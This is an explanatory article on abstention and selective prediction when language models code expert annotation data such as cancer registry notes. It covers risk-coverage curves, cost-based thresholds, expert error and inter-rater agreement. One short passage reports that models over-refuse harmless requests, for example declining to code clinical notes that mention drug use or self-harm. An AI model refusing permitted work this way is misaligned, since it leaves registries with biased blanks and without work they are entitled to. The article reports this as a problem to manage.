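# Selective prediction and abstention in expert annotation with language models: trading coverage against risk

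## What it means for a model to decline to label

Selective prediction, also called selective classification or classification with a reject option, lets a statistical model withhold its output on cases where it would probably be wrong. It has a new use in expert annotation, the work of turning documents into coded data, because language models now fill in fields that clinicians, pathologists, crash analysts and social scientists used to fill in by hand. If every field must be filled, the model produces a forced label wherever it has no good basis for one, and in the finished table that label looks the same as a sound one. Abstention means that the model returns no label, or returns "cannot determine", which leaves a visible gap that somebody can deal with.

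### How expert annotation works

An annotation project starts with a set of cases, such as clinical notes or police crash reports, and a set of variables. A variable is a field to fill in for every case, such as tumour type or the light condition at the time of a collision. The codebook gives the rules for choosing a label for each variable. Trained people read the cases and label them using the codebook. Sometimes two people label the same case so that their supervisor can compare their labels. A project that uses a model scores it against some of these expert labels, called reference labels, which may themselves be wrong.

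Cancer registries do this work continuously. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Registry* (2023), researchers use registry data to look for causes of cancer and compare treatments, health departments use them to investigate possible clusters, and US federal agencies use them to decide where to spend prevention money. Registry records also supply end points for clinical trials and the starting point for survival analysis. Road-safety agencies use coded crash reports in much the same way, for example to assess whether street lighting would prevent collisions.

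The codebooks are long. The *Site Specific Data Item SSDI Manual* (2024) from the North American Association of Central Cancer Registries (NAACCR) covers variables that apply only to particular cancers and runs to more than 460 pages. It lists eight variables for the prostate alone. One is the blood level of PSA, which a coder can usually copy from a report. Others concern the Gleason score, a grade that a pathologist assigns from the look of the tissue, and a coder may have to work out which of several biopsies or operations a score came from.

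The running example is a hypothetical registry that wants several variables coded from each of its 10,000 clinical notes, including tumour type and Ki-67, a measure of how many tumour cells are dividing. A wrong label costs the registry $200 and an expert review costs $12. These figures are invented.

### Coverage and selective risk

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gives the standard definition of a selective classifier as a pair of functions, (f, g). The function f takes a case x and returns a label. The function g takes the same case and returns 1 if the system should accept the label and 0 if it should decline. In practice, g usually compares an uncertainty score for each label with a threshold. The score is higher when the label is more likely to be wrong, so the system accepts labels that score at or below the threshold and declines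 the rest. Most papers instead use a confidence score, which is higher when the label is more likely to be right but ranks the cases in the same way.

Coverage is the share of cases for which the system accepts the model's label. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted labels only. For N cases with reference labels y,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)\, g(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i)},$$

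where ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Suppose the registry accepts 8,000 of the model's labels for tumour type and 400 of them are wrong. Coverage is 80% and selective risk is 5%. Neither number means much without the other. As El-Yaniv and Wiener noted, a classifier reaches zero risk trivially by rejecting everything.

When a model declines to label a case, its prediction can still be kept. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies selective prediction to the identification of molecules from mass spectra, where a wrong annotation can delay or misdirect the diagnosis of a metabolic disease. It keeps a rejected prediction as a lower-confidence candidate that an expert can handle separately. Passing a declined case to a human expert is called deferral. A registry can also leave the field empty.

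The idea goes back to Chow (1957), who in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* studied machines that read poorly printed characters and looked for the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave an optimum rejection rule, which declines a case when its most probable label is not probable enough, given how much worse an error is than a rejection. Both papers assumed full knowledge of the underlying probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped that assumption, named the trade-off between risk and coverage, and asked which combinations of the two a learning algorithm can reach. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the method to deep networks. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, they held the error rate to 2% while covering almost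 60% of the images, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the network's top five. By 2025, Wen, Yao and colleagues had surveyed the work on language models in *Know Your Limits*.

Language models added the question of when to decide whether to label a case. A system can decline after reading the case, partway through the model's written reasoning, or once it has a finished label. Deciding early saves computation but gives the system less to go on, and models are poor at assessing their own ability. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to attempt questions they cannot solve. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, stopped answers midway when success looked unlikely. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When their method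 abandoned 90% of its answers, 64% of the rest were correct, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. The gain is large, but 10% coverage would be useless to most registries.

### A risk-coverage curve from ten cases

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. The registry can draw one from ten notes. It compares the model's tumour-type labels with the reference labels and sorts the notes by the model's confidence, highest first. In this example, the model is wrong on the notes ranked 6, 9 and 10. The registry then accepts only the top note, then the top two, and so on down the list.

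| Notes accepted | Coverage | Wrong labels among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 10% to 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Risk jumps at the sixth note, the first error, and then falls because the labels at ranks 7 and 8 are correct. Stopping at 50% coverage avoids all three errors but also declines two correct labels.

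The right-hand end of the curve, 30%, is the model's error rate when it has to label everything. The rest of the curve depends on how well the uncertainty score ranks errors last. A perfect score would have put the three errors last and kept risk at zero up to 70% coverage. Only the order of the items affects the curve. Calibration, which is whether a stated confidence of 90% means nine right answers in ten, is a separate property. The choice of score can make a large difference. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried two on ImageNet, this time counting only the top answer, and at 60% coverage the error rate was 10% with one and more than 20% with the other.

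To compare many systems, researchers summarize each system's curve by the area under it, which is roughly the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. A smaller area is better, and for the ten notes it is 0.096. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, call this area the foremost metric in the field.

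A registry that chooses between models by area can still choose the wrong one. Suppose a second model also makes three errors, at ranks 7, 8 and 10. Its area is 0.092, slightly better than the first model's. At 80% coverage, however, two of its eight accepted labels are wrong, a selective risk of 25% against the first model's 12.5%. At those rates, a registry that accepted 8,000 of its 10,000 notes would get 2,000 wrong labels from the second model and 1,000 from the first. At 60% coverage the second model is better, with a selective risk of zero against 16.7%.

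In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) make another objection, that the area gives too much weight to confident errors. In a list of ten cases ranked from most to least confident, an error at rank 1 adds 29 times as much to the area as an error at rank 10. They propose averaging the number of accepted errors divided by all cases, including declined ones, which reduces that ratio to 10. This changed the ranking of methods on five of their six data sets. It does not help the registry choose, though, because both imaginary models score exactly 0.08.

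Traub and colleagues recommend such averages for developing methods, and selective risk at a fixed operating point for applications. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to fix that point. One is to cap the risk and seek the highest coverage, and the other is to set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest risk. A registry with a published accuracy standard would presumably start by capping the risk, while one with two reviewers and a deadline may have to start with a minimum coverage.

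### Four reasons for a blank

The formulas count every declined case the same way, but an empty field in a real table can have at least four causes, which need different remedies.

A model may be unsure of a label even when the document contains the answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right relation between the input and the label, from novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. A note that describes two tumours in one patient might cause ambiguity, and a scanned form from an unfamiliar hospital might be novel. In both cases an expert can often read the document and supply the label.

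Sometimes the text lacks the evidence needed to choose a label. If nobody recorded a Ki-67 result, an expert with the same note will do no better than the model, and the $12 is wasted. The registry needs another document, such as the pathology report. Many codebooks provide codes for this situation. WorldVistA's *THYMUS (8) ONCO NEOADJUVANT THERAPY TREATMENT EFFECT (167.6)*, a code list for how a thymus tumour responded to treatment before surgery, has one code for patients who had no such treatment and another for patients who had it but whose response is undocumented or impossible to determine. A model that picks the second code has labelled the case, and the label can be right or wrong. A system has to store this label separately from an abstention, even though the code's wording is close to "cannot determine". A coarser WorldVistA list, on lymph nodes, puts "not stated", "cannot be assessed"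 and "not documented in patient record" under a single entry, so nobody can later recover which applied.

Codebooks also differ in how much evidence they require. Under the Texas Cancer Registry's *Cancer Reporting Handbook* (2004), a coder enters April if the only information about a diagnosis date is "spring", and enters all nines if there is no basis for an estimate. An analyst who later sees April cannot tell whether the note gave the month.

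A third cause is a codebook that permits two labels or does not foresee the situation, even though the evidence is clear. US cancer registrars meet this often enough that the National Cancer Institute's surveillance programme, SEER, runs an inquiry system for it. The institute's *Quality Assurance Tools* explains that designated registrars submit questions, the programme's experts answer them, and all registrars can search the results. One exchange published by SEER (2024) concerned a patient who had cryoablation, the freezing of a tumour, after a change in the treatment plan. SEER ruled that the cryoablation belonged to the second course of treatment, not the first, because everything after a change of plan does. Such a ruling applies to every similar note, while a single expert's opinion would apply only to the note they were sent.

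The fourth cause is a refusal on policy grounds. Developers train language models to turn down requests that look unsafe or intrusive. This training can go too far, and Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which models turned down harmless requests. Clinical notes mention drug use, self-harm and identifiable personal details, so a model could well refuse to code a note that it is able to code. The remedy is a different prompt or a different model. Until the registry finds one that works, its blanks may be concentrated in particular groups of patients.

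A threshold on the uncertainty score properly handles only cases where the model is unsure. Wen and colleagues observe that a model's confidence does not easily capture whether a question is answerable or whether answering it is acceptable. Asking the model to give a reason for each blank is probably worthwhile, but the registry would need to check those reasons like any other model output.

### Declining a case and declining a variable

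Besides declining model labels on single notes, a registry can decline a whole variable, which means it accepts no model label on that variable for any note, however confident the model is. The registry uses a threshold to decide on single notes thousands of times a day, but people decide whether to decline a variable, usually once, after looking at a sample.

Registries already drop whole variables for reasons unrelated to models. The last chapter of NAACCR's manual lists variables that the standard setters no longer require. These include five detailed variables on HER2, a protein used to guide breast cancer treatment, but the overall HER2 summary is still a current breast variable.

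With a model in the workflow, the obvious candidates are low-agreement variables, on which trained experts, working separately, often give different labels. Raw agreement is a poor way to find them. Two coders who both write "absent" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, whether or not they can recognise the rare exception. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement between two coders beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

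$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each coder had handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose two registrars code 100 notes for perineural invasion, the growth of a tumour along a nerve. They agree on "absent" for 80 notes and on "present" for 10. They disagree on the other 10, and each registrar enters "present" on five of those. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each registrar uses "absent" 85% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. If each registrar had used the two labels equally often, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

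Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the same 100 notes, it also comes to about 0.61. Its advantage is that it works with any number of coders, even when some of them skipped notes. It can also weight disagreements on an ordered scale by their size, so that a Gleason score of 6 against 7 counts less than 6 against 9.

When experts disagree, selective risk also depends on whose labels count as correct. A model that matched the first registrar on all 100 notes would have a 10% error rate against the second. Abstention can lower that rate only if the uncertainty score happens to be higher on the notes where the two registrars differ.

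## Pricing a wrong label, an expert review and an empty field

To choose a point on its risk-coverage curve, the registry has to decide how bad a wrong label is compared with an expert review or an empty field. In 1957, as an alternative to fixing the rejection rate, Chow proposed that the designer assign a weight to each consequence in advance and minimise the expected total weight.

### Chow's rule

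Take one note and the model's label for it. Let p be the probability that the label is right, E the cost of a wrong label and R the cost of an expert review. If the registry accepts the label, it pays nothing when the label is right and E when it is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p)E. If it sends the note to an expert who never makes mistakes, it pays R. Accepting is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,E < R, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{R}{E}.$$

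With E at $200 and R at $12, the registry should accept labels above p = 0.94. A label with p = 0.97 has an expected cost of $6, half the price of a review, while one with p = 0.90 has an expected cost of $20. The choice on one note does not change the cost of any other, so taking the cheaper option each time gives the lowest total. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two prices, so it would be the same with a review at $24 and an error at $400.

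The rule assumes that p is an accurate probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) provides a clear example, in which support tickets are sorted into eight categories. It assigns a loss of 0 to a correct label, 1 to a human decision and 5 to a wrong label, which gives a threshold of 0.80. For a simple classifier based on word counts, however, 0.60 gave the lowest loss of the five thresholds tested, because the classifier was underconfident. Gupta's figures imply that its labels were right about 85% of the time when scores were between 0.60 and 0.70, which makes them worth accepting, but about 73% of the time when scores were between 0.50 and 0.60.

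The language models were overconfident. GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples, reported full confidence on every ticket but was right on 46%. Gupta then rescaled the models' confidence to match their observed accuracy. At the 0.80 threshold, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt sent every ticket to a person, and the eighth accepted 19 of 1,000. These were small or fairly old models, and their prompts listed the categories without defining them, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

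### Experts who make mistakes

Experts also get labels wrong. If the registry's experts are wrong 3% of the time, the expected cost of a review is $12 plus 3% of the $200 cost of an error, or $18. The registry should then accept labels when (1 − p) × 200 is below 18, which lowers the threshold from 0.94 to 0.91.

In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) derived the general rule for systems in which a small model passes hard cases to a larger one. Deferral is worthwhile when the second decider's advantage in accuracy is worth more than the fee. In the registry's terms, the condition is (a − p)E > R, where a is the expert's probability of being right.

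The expert's accuracy may differ from note to note. Suppose that experts are right on only 80% of notes with contradictory pathology reports. Reviewing one of those notes has an expected cost of 12 + 0.20 × 200 = $52, so the registry should accept the model's label whenever p is above 0.74. In the extreme case that Jitkrittum and colleagues describe, the labels are so noisy that both the model and the expert perform at chance. A rule based only on the model's confidence sends those cases to the expert, and the registry pays the $12 fee without getting a more accurate label. The same arithmetic applies to low-agreement variables.

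Most accounts leave out expert error. Gupta assumes that people route every deferred ticket correctly. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat human labels as the truth in *HyPAC*, a method for dividing annotation between language models and people.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, account for reviewer error. Their classifier predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon, and without any review it was right on 92.7% of days. The classifier was right on about 93% of the days that their method sent for review, so a reviewer had to do better than that to raise accuracy. Overall accuracy fell to 91.3% with simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time and rose to 93.6% with those who were right 95% of the time. Yu and colleagues recommend estimating reviewer accuracy from audited decisions, which for a registry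 would mean having other experts recheck a sample of reviewed notes.

### When one kind of error is worse

For many yes/no variables, missing a "yes" does more harm than wrongly entering one. Suppose a false "present" for perineural invasion costs $50, a false "absent" costs $500 and a review costs $10. Let q be the probability that the true answer is "present", and assume for now that experts make no errors.

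- Accepting "present" has an expected cost of (1 − q) × 50, which is below $10 when q is above 0.80.
- Accepting "absent" has an expected cost of q × 500, which is below $10 when q is below 0.02.
- Between 0.02 and 0.80, the registry should pay for a review.

If both kinds of error cost the same, the two limits would be symmetrical. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a review costs a fifth as much as an error, so the rule accepts "yes" above 0.8 and "no" below 0.2.

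If the registry could not review any notes, the cheapest policy would be to enter "present" whenever q exceeded 50/(50 + 500), or 0.09. It would then record invasion in some notes where absence was almost ten times as likely. Labeling a note at that threshold without review has an expected cost of about $45, so a review that costs less is worth buying for some notes. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a similar break-even price for a whole workload.

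If experts are wrong 3% of the time whatever the true answer, the upper limit drops from 0.80 to 0.61, while the lower one rises only from 0.020 to 0.024. The upper limit drops more because, when a note probably does describe invasion, sending it to an expert who might be wrong risks a $500 miss to avoid a $50 false alarm.

The lower limit is hard to apply because it depends on very small probabilities. Yu and colleagues set the penalty for a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1, so their system should accept "safe" only when the risk of error is below 1%. They built a separate model of that risk from 1,195 days of data. It ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, but it led to reviews on 44% of days instead of 31% and raised the average daily penalty from 0.416 to 0.567. A registry would have the same trouble. If it checked 200 notes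 that each had a 2% chance of being "present", it should expect to find four "present" notes, but two or seven would not be surprising.

### The price of an empty field

A registry can also leave the field permanently empty, at a cost of B. For tumour type, with experts who are wrong 3% of the time, accepting the model's label costs (1 − p) × $200, expert review costs $18 and an empty field costs B. The registry should choose the cheapest option.

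If these prices are the same for every note, the registry can decide what to do with all the declined cases by comparing B with the $18 price of a review. At B = $60, it should review them all. At B = $5, it should leave them all empty and raise its threshold to 0.975, because declining a doubtful label now costs $5 for a blank instead of $18 for a review. An empty field is therefore the best choice when B is below both $18 and the expected cost of accepting the label.

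Using both reviews and blanks can make sense when some notes are harder for experts than others. If B is $40, a blank becomes cheaper than a review once experts are wrong on more than 14% of notes of that kind, because at 14% a review has an expected cost of 12 + 0.14 × 200 = $40. A blank is also better than a review when the note does not contain the answer, as with the unrecorded Ki-67 result.

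B is the hardest price to estimate. It includes the loss of a case from later studies and perhaps the cost of searching for the missing result. It probably also rises with the number of blanks. A few scattered blanks do little harm, but hundreds from one hospital could distort a comparison between hospitals.

Many scoring rules for language models sidestep the problem by setting the price of a blank at zero. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, a benchmark of 15,000 questions, charge for needless refusals. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs L, which depends on the question, and a refusal to answer an answerable question costs C. The model should answer when

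$$p \ge \frac{L - C}{1 + L}.$$

For L = 10, the threshold is 0.91 if refusals carry no penalty and 0.73 if the penalty is 2. Lei and colleagues compared 20 models at refusal penalties from 0 to 64. The ranking was stable between 0.5 and 4 but changed substantially at 16 and above, where models that attempted more questions did better. A registry that has not set a penalty for empty fields may therefore choose the wrong model as well as the wrong threshold.

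### Minimising cost, capping errors or fitting a budget

Organisations often state their goal as an accuracy standard or a number of staff instead of a set of prices. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compared minimising expected cost with the two goals described earlier, a cap on selective risk and a minimum coverage. It proved that the best strategy in all three cases is a threshold on a label's expected loss, with only the value of the threshold differing between them.

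Gupta's results for the word-count classifier show how much the answers can differ. Costs are in units of one human decision, and the thresholds apply to the classifier's confidence.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, accept all | 100% | 15.3% | 0.763 |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 7.9% | 0.510 |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 5.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 3.2% | 0.494 |
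| 0.80 | 48.7% | 1.8% | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 0.6% | 0.673 |

A manager who wants the lowest cost should choose 0.60. One who must keep selective risk below 2% should choose 0.80, which has the highest coverage of the settings that meet that cap. If the staff can handle only 20% of tickets, the manager should choose 0.50.

The cap and the budget both imply prices. Moving from 0.60 to 0.80 adds about 22 human decisions per 100 tickets and avoids 2.6 errors, or roughly eight decisions for each error avoided. That is too many if an error costs only as much as five decisions. The 20% budget has the opposite problem. Moving from 0.50 to 0.60 would save about 1.4 units for every unit spent on extra staff time, so the manager has a good case for hiring. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, any limit on deferrals is equivalent to some price per deferral, which economists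 call a shadow price.

An error cap can apply to the model's accepted labels alone or to the whole table, including the labels that experts supplied. Users of the registry see the whole table. In the earlier tumour-type example, with a selective risk of 5%, experts who are wrong on 3% of the 2,000 declined notes would add 60 errors to the model's 400, for an overall error rate of 4.6%. Zeng and colleagues cap this overall rate and look for the cheapest way to meet it. On a set of mathematics problems, they cut annotation costs by 78.5% compared with using only experts, while keeping errors below 5%. They treated human answers as correct, which was reasonable for those problems but would not be for a cancer registry. *READY or Not* (2026) also chooses the cheapest policy that meets a reliability target, but it includes the results of human review in the reliability figure. In either case,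 a policy that meets a cap on past data may not meet it on new data, and guaranteeing that it will takes further statistical work.

When the review budget is fixed and some errors cost more than others, the registry should review the notes where it expects to save the most, which may not be the notes most likely to be wrong. In the perineural invasion example, an "absent" with a 5% chance of being wrong has an expected cost of $25, so a $10 review saves $15. A "present" with a 40% chance of being wrong has an expected cost of $20, so the same review saves only $10. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can fix the error.

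### Harms that people do not want to price

Some people object that a wrong diagnosis or a wrongly coded court record has no dollar value. Franc and colleagues partly agree, noting that prices are hard to set when errors and rejections have different physical units. A cap on errors avoids this problem, as do the limits on rejection rates in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018).

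The usual reply is that any threshold implies how much worse one error is than another, even if nobody has written it down. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, on evaluating medical tests, gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at his threshold are 80 to 20. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *The ACUTE Protocol*. They start with separate payoffs for trusting or rejecting right and wrong outputs, and show that these four payoffs reduce to a single number, the threshold.

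If experts were perfect, a confidence threshold of 0.90 for accepting labels would imply that an error costs ten times as much as a review, and a threshold of 0.99 would imply a hundred times. If experts are wrong 3% of the time, the implied cost of an error is R/(0.97 − t), where R is the cost of a review and t is the threshold. At $12 per review, a threshold of 0.96 implies that an error costs $1,200. No error cost can justify a threshold of 0.98, because it would send labels that are 97.5% likely to be right to experts who are right 97% of the time.

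This reply shows that a manager who refuses to name a price still sets one by choosing a threshold. The implied price may not reflect what anyone believes, since the manager may have copied the threshold from an old standard. The reply also leaves open whose price should count when the registry pays for reviews and patients suffer from the errors.

### Eliciting the ratio and testing it

Asking experts about trade-offs is easier than asking them about dollars. The registry could ask, "If 100 labels like these came in, how many would have to be wrong before you wanted all of them checked?" An expert who answers five is treating one wrong label as equivalent to 20 reviews. The registry could then ask how many notes the expert would review to prevent one wrong label, and go over the two answers together if they differ. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* helps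 clinicians make such judgements by labelling the threshold axis of its graphs "preference" and printing the exchange rates beside it.

For a registry with dozens of variables, ranking them may be quicker. Lei and colleagues used best-worst scaling, in which a judge sees four items and picks the ones where a mistake would matter most and least. A statistical model turns many such choices into a severity scale. Language models did most of the judging, and on 1,500 items their ranking correlated at 0.71 with one from 25 people. That is good enough for a first draft, but the registry's experts should correct it. They would also need to put dollar values on mistakes in a few variables, because the choices give only relative severity.

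The cost of a review is easier to measure. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, multiplies reviewers' time by their hourly rate.

Experts will not all give the same ratio, and *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can hold different thresholds too. The registry should therefore test a range of error costs. With expert error at 3% and reviews at $12, its threshold is 0.97 − 12/E, where E is the cost of an error in dollars. At the assumed cost of $200, the threshold is 0.91. It should be 0.85 if an error costs $100 and 0.94 if it costs $400.

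Misjudging the cost of a wrong label often loses little money, because it affects only notes between the threshold used and the correct one. Suppose the true cost is $200 but the registry believes it is $100. The registry then accepts notes between 0.85 and 0.91 that it should have reviewed, and loses at most $12 on each, or $6 on average if they are evenly spread. With 1,000 notes in that range, it loses $6,000. If it instead believed the cost was $400, it would needlessly review notes between 0.91 and 0.94, at an average loss of $3 each.

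Gupta found similarly small shifts in the ticket data. Doubling the cost of a wrong label from 5 to 10 moved the best threshold from 0.65 to 0.71, on a finer grid than the one in the table. The chosen policy beat both accepting everything and reviewing everything in 14 of 16 combinations of prices. A factor of two matters more when review costs about as much as it saves. In Yu and colleagues' study, review cost slightly more than full automation when a missed warm day was priced at 5, but saved 19% when it was priced at 10. A factor of two also matters more for rare findings. Doubling the $500 cost of a miss moves the lower limit for perineural invasion to 0.01, and halving it moves the limit to 0.04. If invasion is rare, thousands of notes could lie between those values.

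### Telling the model the prices

Putting the prices in the prompt and letting the model decide when to abstain would be simpler, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models' abstention rates hardly changed with the penalty for a wrong answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* varied that penalty from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right answer. When Wang and colleagues instead applied the correct threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence, scores improved for all ten models on a set of very hard questions. But the models were so overconfident that they all still scored below zero at high penalties, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

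*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that leading models ignored penalties in the prompt. By contrast, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B abstained more often when its instructions set a higher confidence threshold. Models may follow a given threshold more easily than they work one out from a penalty. When Lei and colleagues asked four newer models to consider the risk of each question before answering, the effect ranged from almost nothing to a gain of 0.14 on a score from 0 to 1. For now, a registry should apply the threshold in its own software, where it can also change a price without rewriting and retesting the prompt.

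## Finding out why experts disagree on a variable

When alpha between two registrars is low for perineural invasion, the codebook may be vague, the notes may contain nothing about nerves, or one registrar may be careless or poorly trained. Pathologists themselves may also differ over what counts as invasion. Or the registrars may rarely disagree, and alpha may be low only because invasion is rare. The registry can test for each of these causes except disagreement among pathologists, which it can only infer by ruling out the others. It should do this before deciding whether to let a model code the variable.

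### Agreement on 14 tasks

Agreement varies a great deal between variables, even when the coders stay the same. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) chose one yes/no variable from each of 14 published political-science studies and drew 100 texts at random from each study's material. The three authors, all PhD students, and 13 language models released between 2024 and 2026 each labelled every text independently, using the same codebooks. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who labelled 20 texts each.

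The table gives the results for the three human coders. Raw agreement is the share of texts on which two coders gave the same label, averaged over the three pairs.

| Variable | Krippendorff's alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.869 | 98.7% |
| Taxes | 0.745 | 93.3% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.734 | 88.0% |
| Finance | 0.639 | 86.0% |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.460 | 84.7% |
| Climate security | 0.431 | 87.3% |
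| Gun control | 0.411 | 72.0% |
| Western dysfunction | 0.392 | 88.7% |
| Fund allocation | 0.382 | 85.3% |
| Commercial issues | 0.372 | 90.0% |
| Art of rulership | 0.363 | 75.3% |
| Adversary's domestic politics | 0.266 | 64.0% |
| Smoking ban enforcement | 0.224 | 70.0% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.022 | 53.3% |

For emotive rhetoric, the coders agreed slightly less often than would be expected by chance. The raw agreement figure implies that all three gave the same label on only 30 of the 100 texts.

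These coders had no training, pilot round or discussion of hard cases, so a trained team would probably agree more. They also worked from codebooks they had rebuilt from the published articles, because few of the studies had released their coding instructions. As a check, Nakamura and colleagues coded texts from three more studies using the original instructions. In the two studies that had kept each original coder's labels, the new coders agreed with one another about as well as the original coders had (alphas of 0.51 against 0.45, and 0.55 against 0.56).

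### When a rare label lowers alpha

Commercial issues had higher raw agreement than fiscal policy, 90% against 88%, but about half the alpha. Alpha measures improvement over chance agreement, which was higher for commercial issues because "yes" was rare. The published figures imply that coders entered "yes" on about 9% of the texts for commercial issues, so coders labelling at random in those proportions would have agreed 84% of the time. For fiscal policy, where the less common label made up about a third of the total, they would have agreed only 55% of the time.

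A single label can then change the result. Suppose two registrars code 100 notes for a rare finding. Both enter "present" on two notes and "absent" on 96, and each registrar alone enters "present" on one of the other two. Kappa is 0.66. If one registrar changes one of the shared "present" labels to "absent", kappa falls to 0.39, although raw agreement only drops from 98% to 97%.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that this problem tends to arise with two coders and two labels once one label exceeds 60% of cases. It recommends using Gwet's AC1 instead, whose estimate of chance agreement shrinks as a label becomes rarer. In the example, AC1 is 0.98 before the change and 0.97 after it. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against judging AC1 by the usual benchmarks for kappa, since the two coefficients are not comparable.

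A high AC1 does not prove that the coders can recognise the rare finding. In *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, clinicians' ratings of the language and clarity of hospital discharge summaries had an alpha of 0.02 but scored 0.88 on AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scales. Most summaries scored well, which lowers alpha, but the low alpha may also mean that the raters could not tell better summaries from worse ones.

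Agreement on each label separately is more informative, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises. In the example, at least one registrar entered "present" on four notes, and both did on two of them. Four notes are too few to judge by. The registry should have both registrars code perhaps 50 more notes that the model or a keyword search marks as likely to be "present". It should leave these notes out of the overall alpha, because they are not a random sample. If the registrars agree well on them, rarity caused the low alpha.

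### Careless and untrained coders

If three or more people code a variable, measuring agreement for each pair can show whether one person causes most of the disagreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement fell when a new annotator joined for the third round. The newcomer's AC1 was 0.08 with one experienced annotator and 0.11 with the other. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a project on arguments with unstated parts, alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches that used the same guidelines, mainly because different people had coded them.

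Researchers can test for carelessness by giving coders some of the same notes again after a few weeks, without showing them their earlier labels. A careless coder will often label them differently. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that computes this self-agreement as well as agreement between coders.

Coders who are consistent with themselves can still disagree with one another. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were in meaning, then showed them some pairs again, much later and in reverse order. Individuals rated the repeated pairs very consistently, but alpha between raters was only 0.329. Carelessness cannot explain that result, and the raters probably had different but settled ideas of what similarity in meaning is.

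The opposite result is harder to interpret, because conscientious experts can also change their minds. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The registry should therefore have the registrar recode an easy variable, such as tumour site, along with the difficult one, because a careless registrar will be inconsistent on both.

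Repeat labeling does not catch an annotator who misreads a rule the same way every time. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations on which most human annotators and most models disagreed about the user's intent. Some annotators had treated related categories as alternatives, when the instructions were to judge each one separately. More training would fix this, but someone had to compare the disputed cases with the instructions to find the problem.

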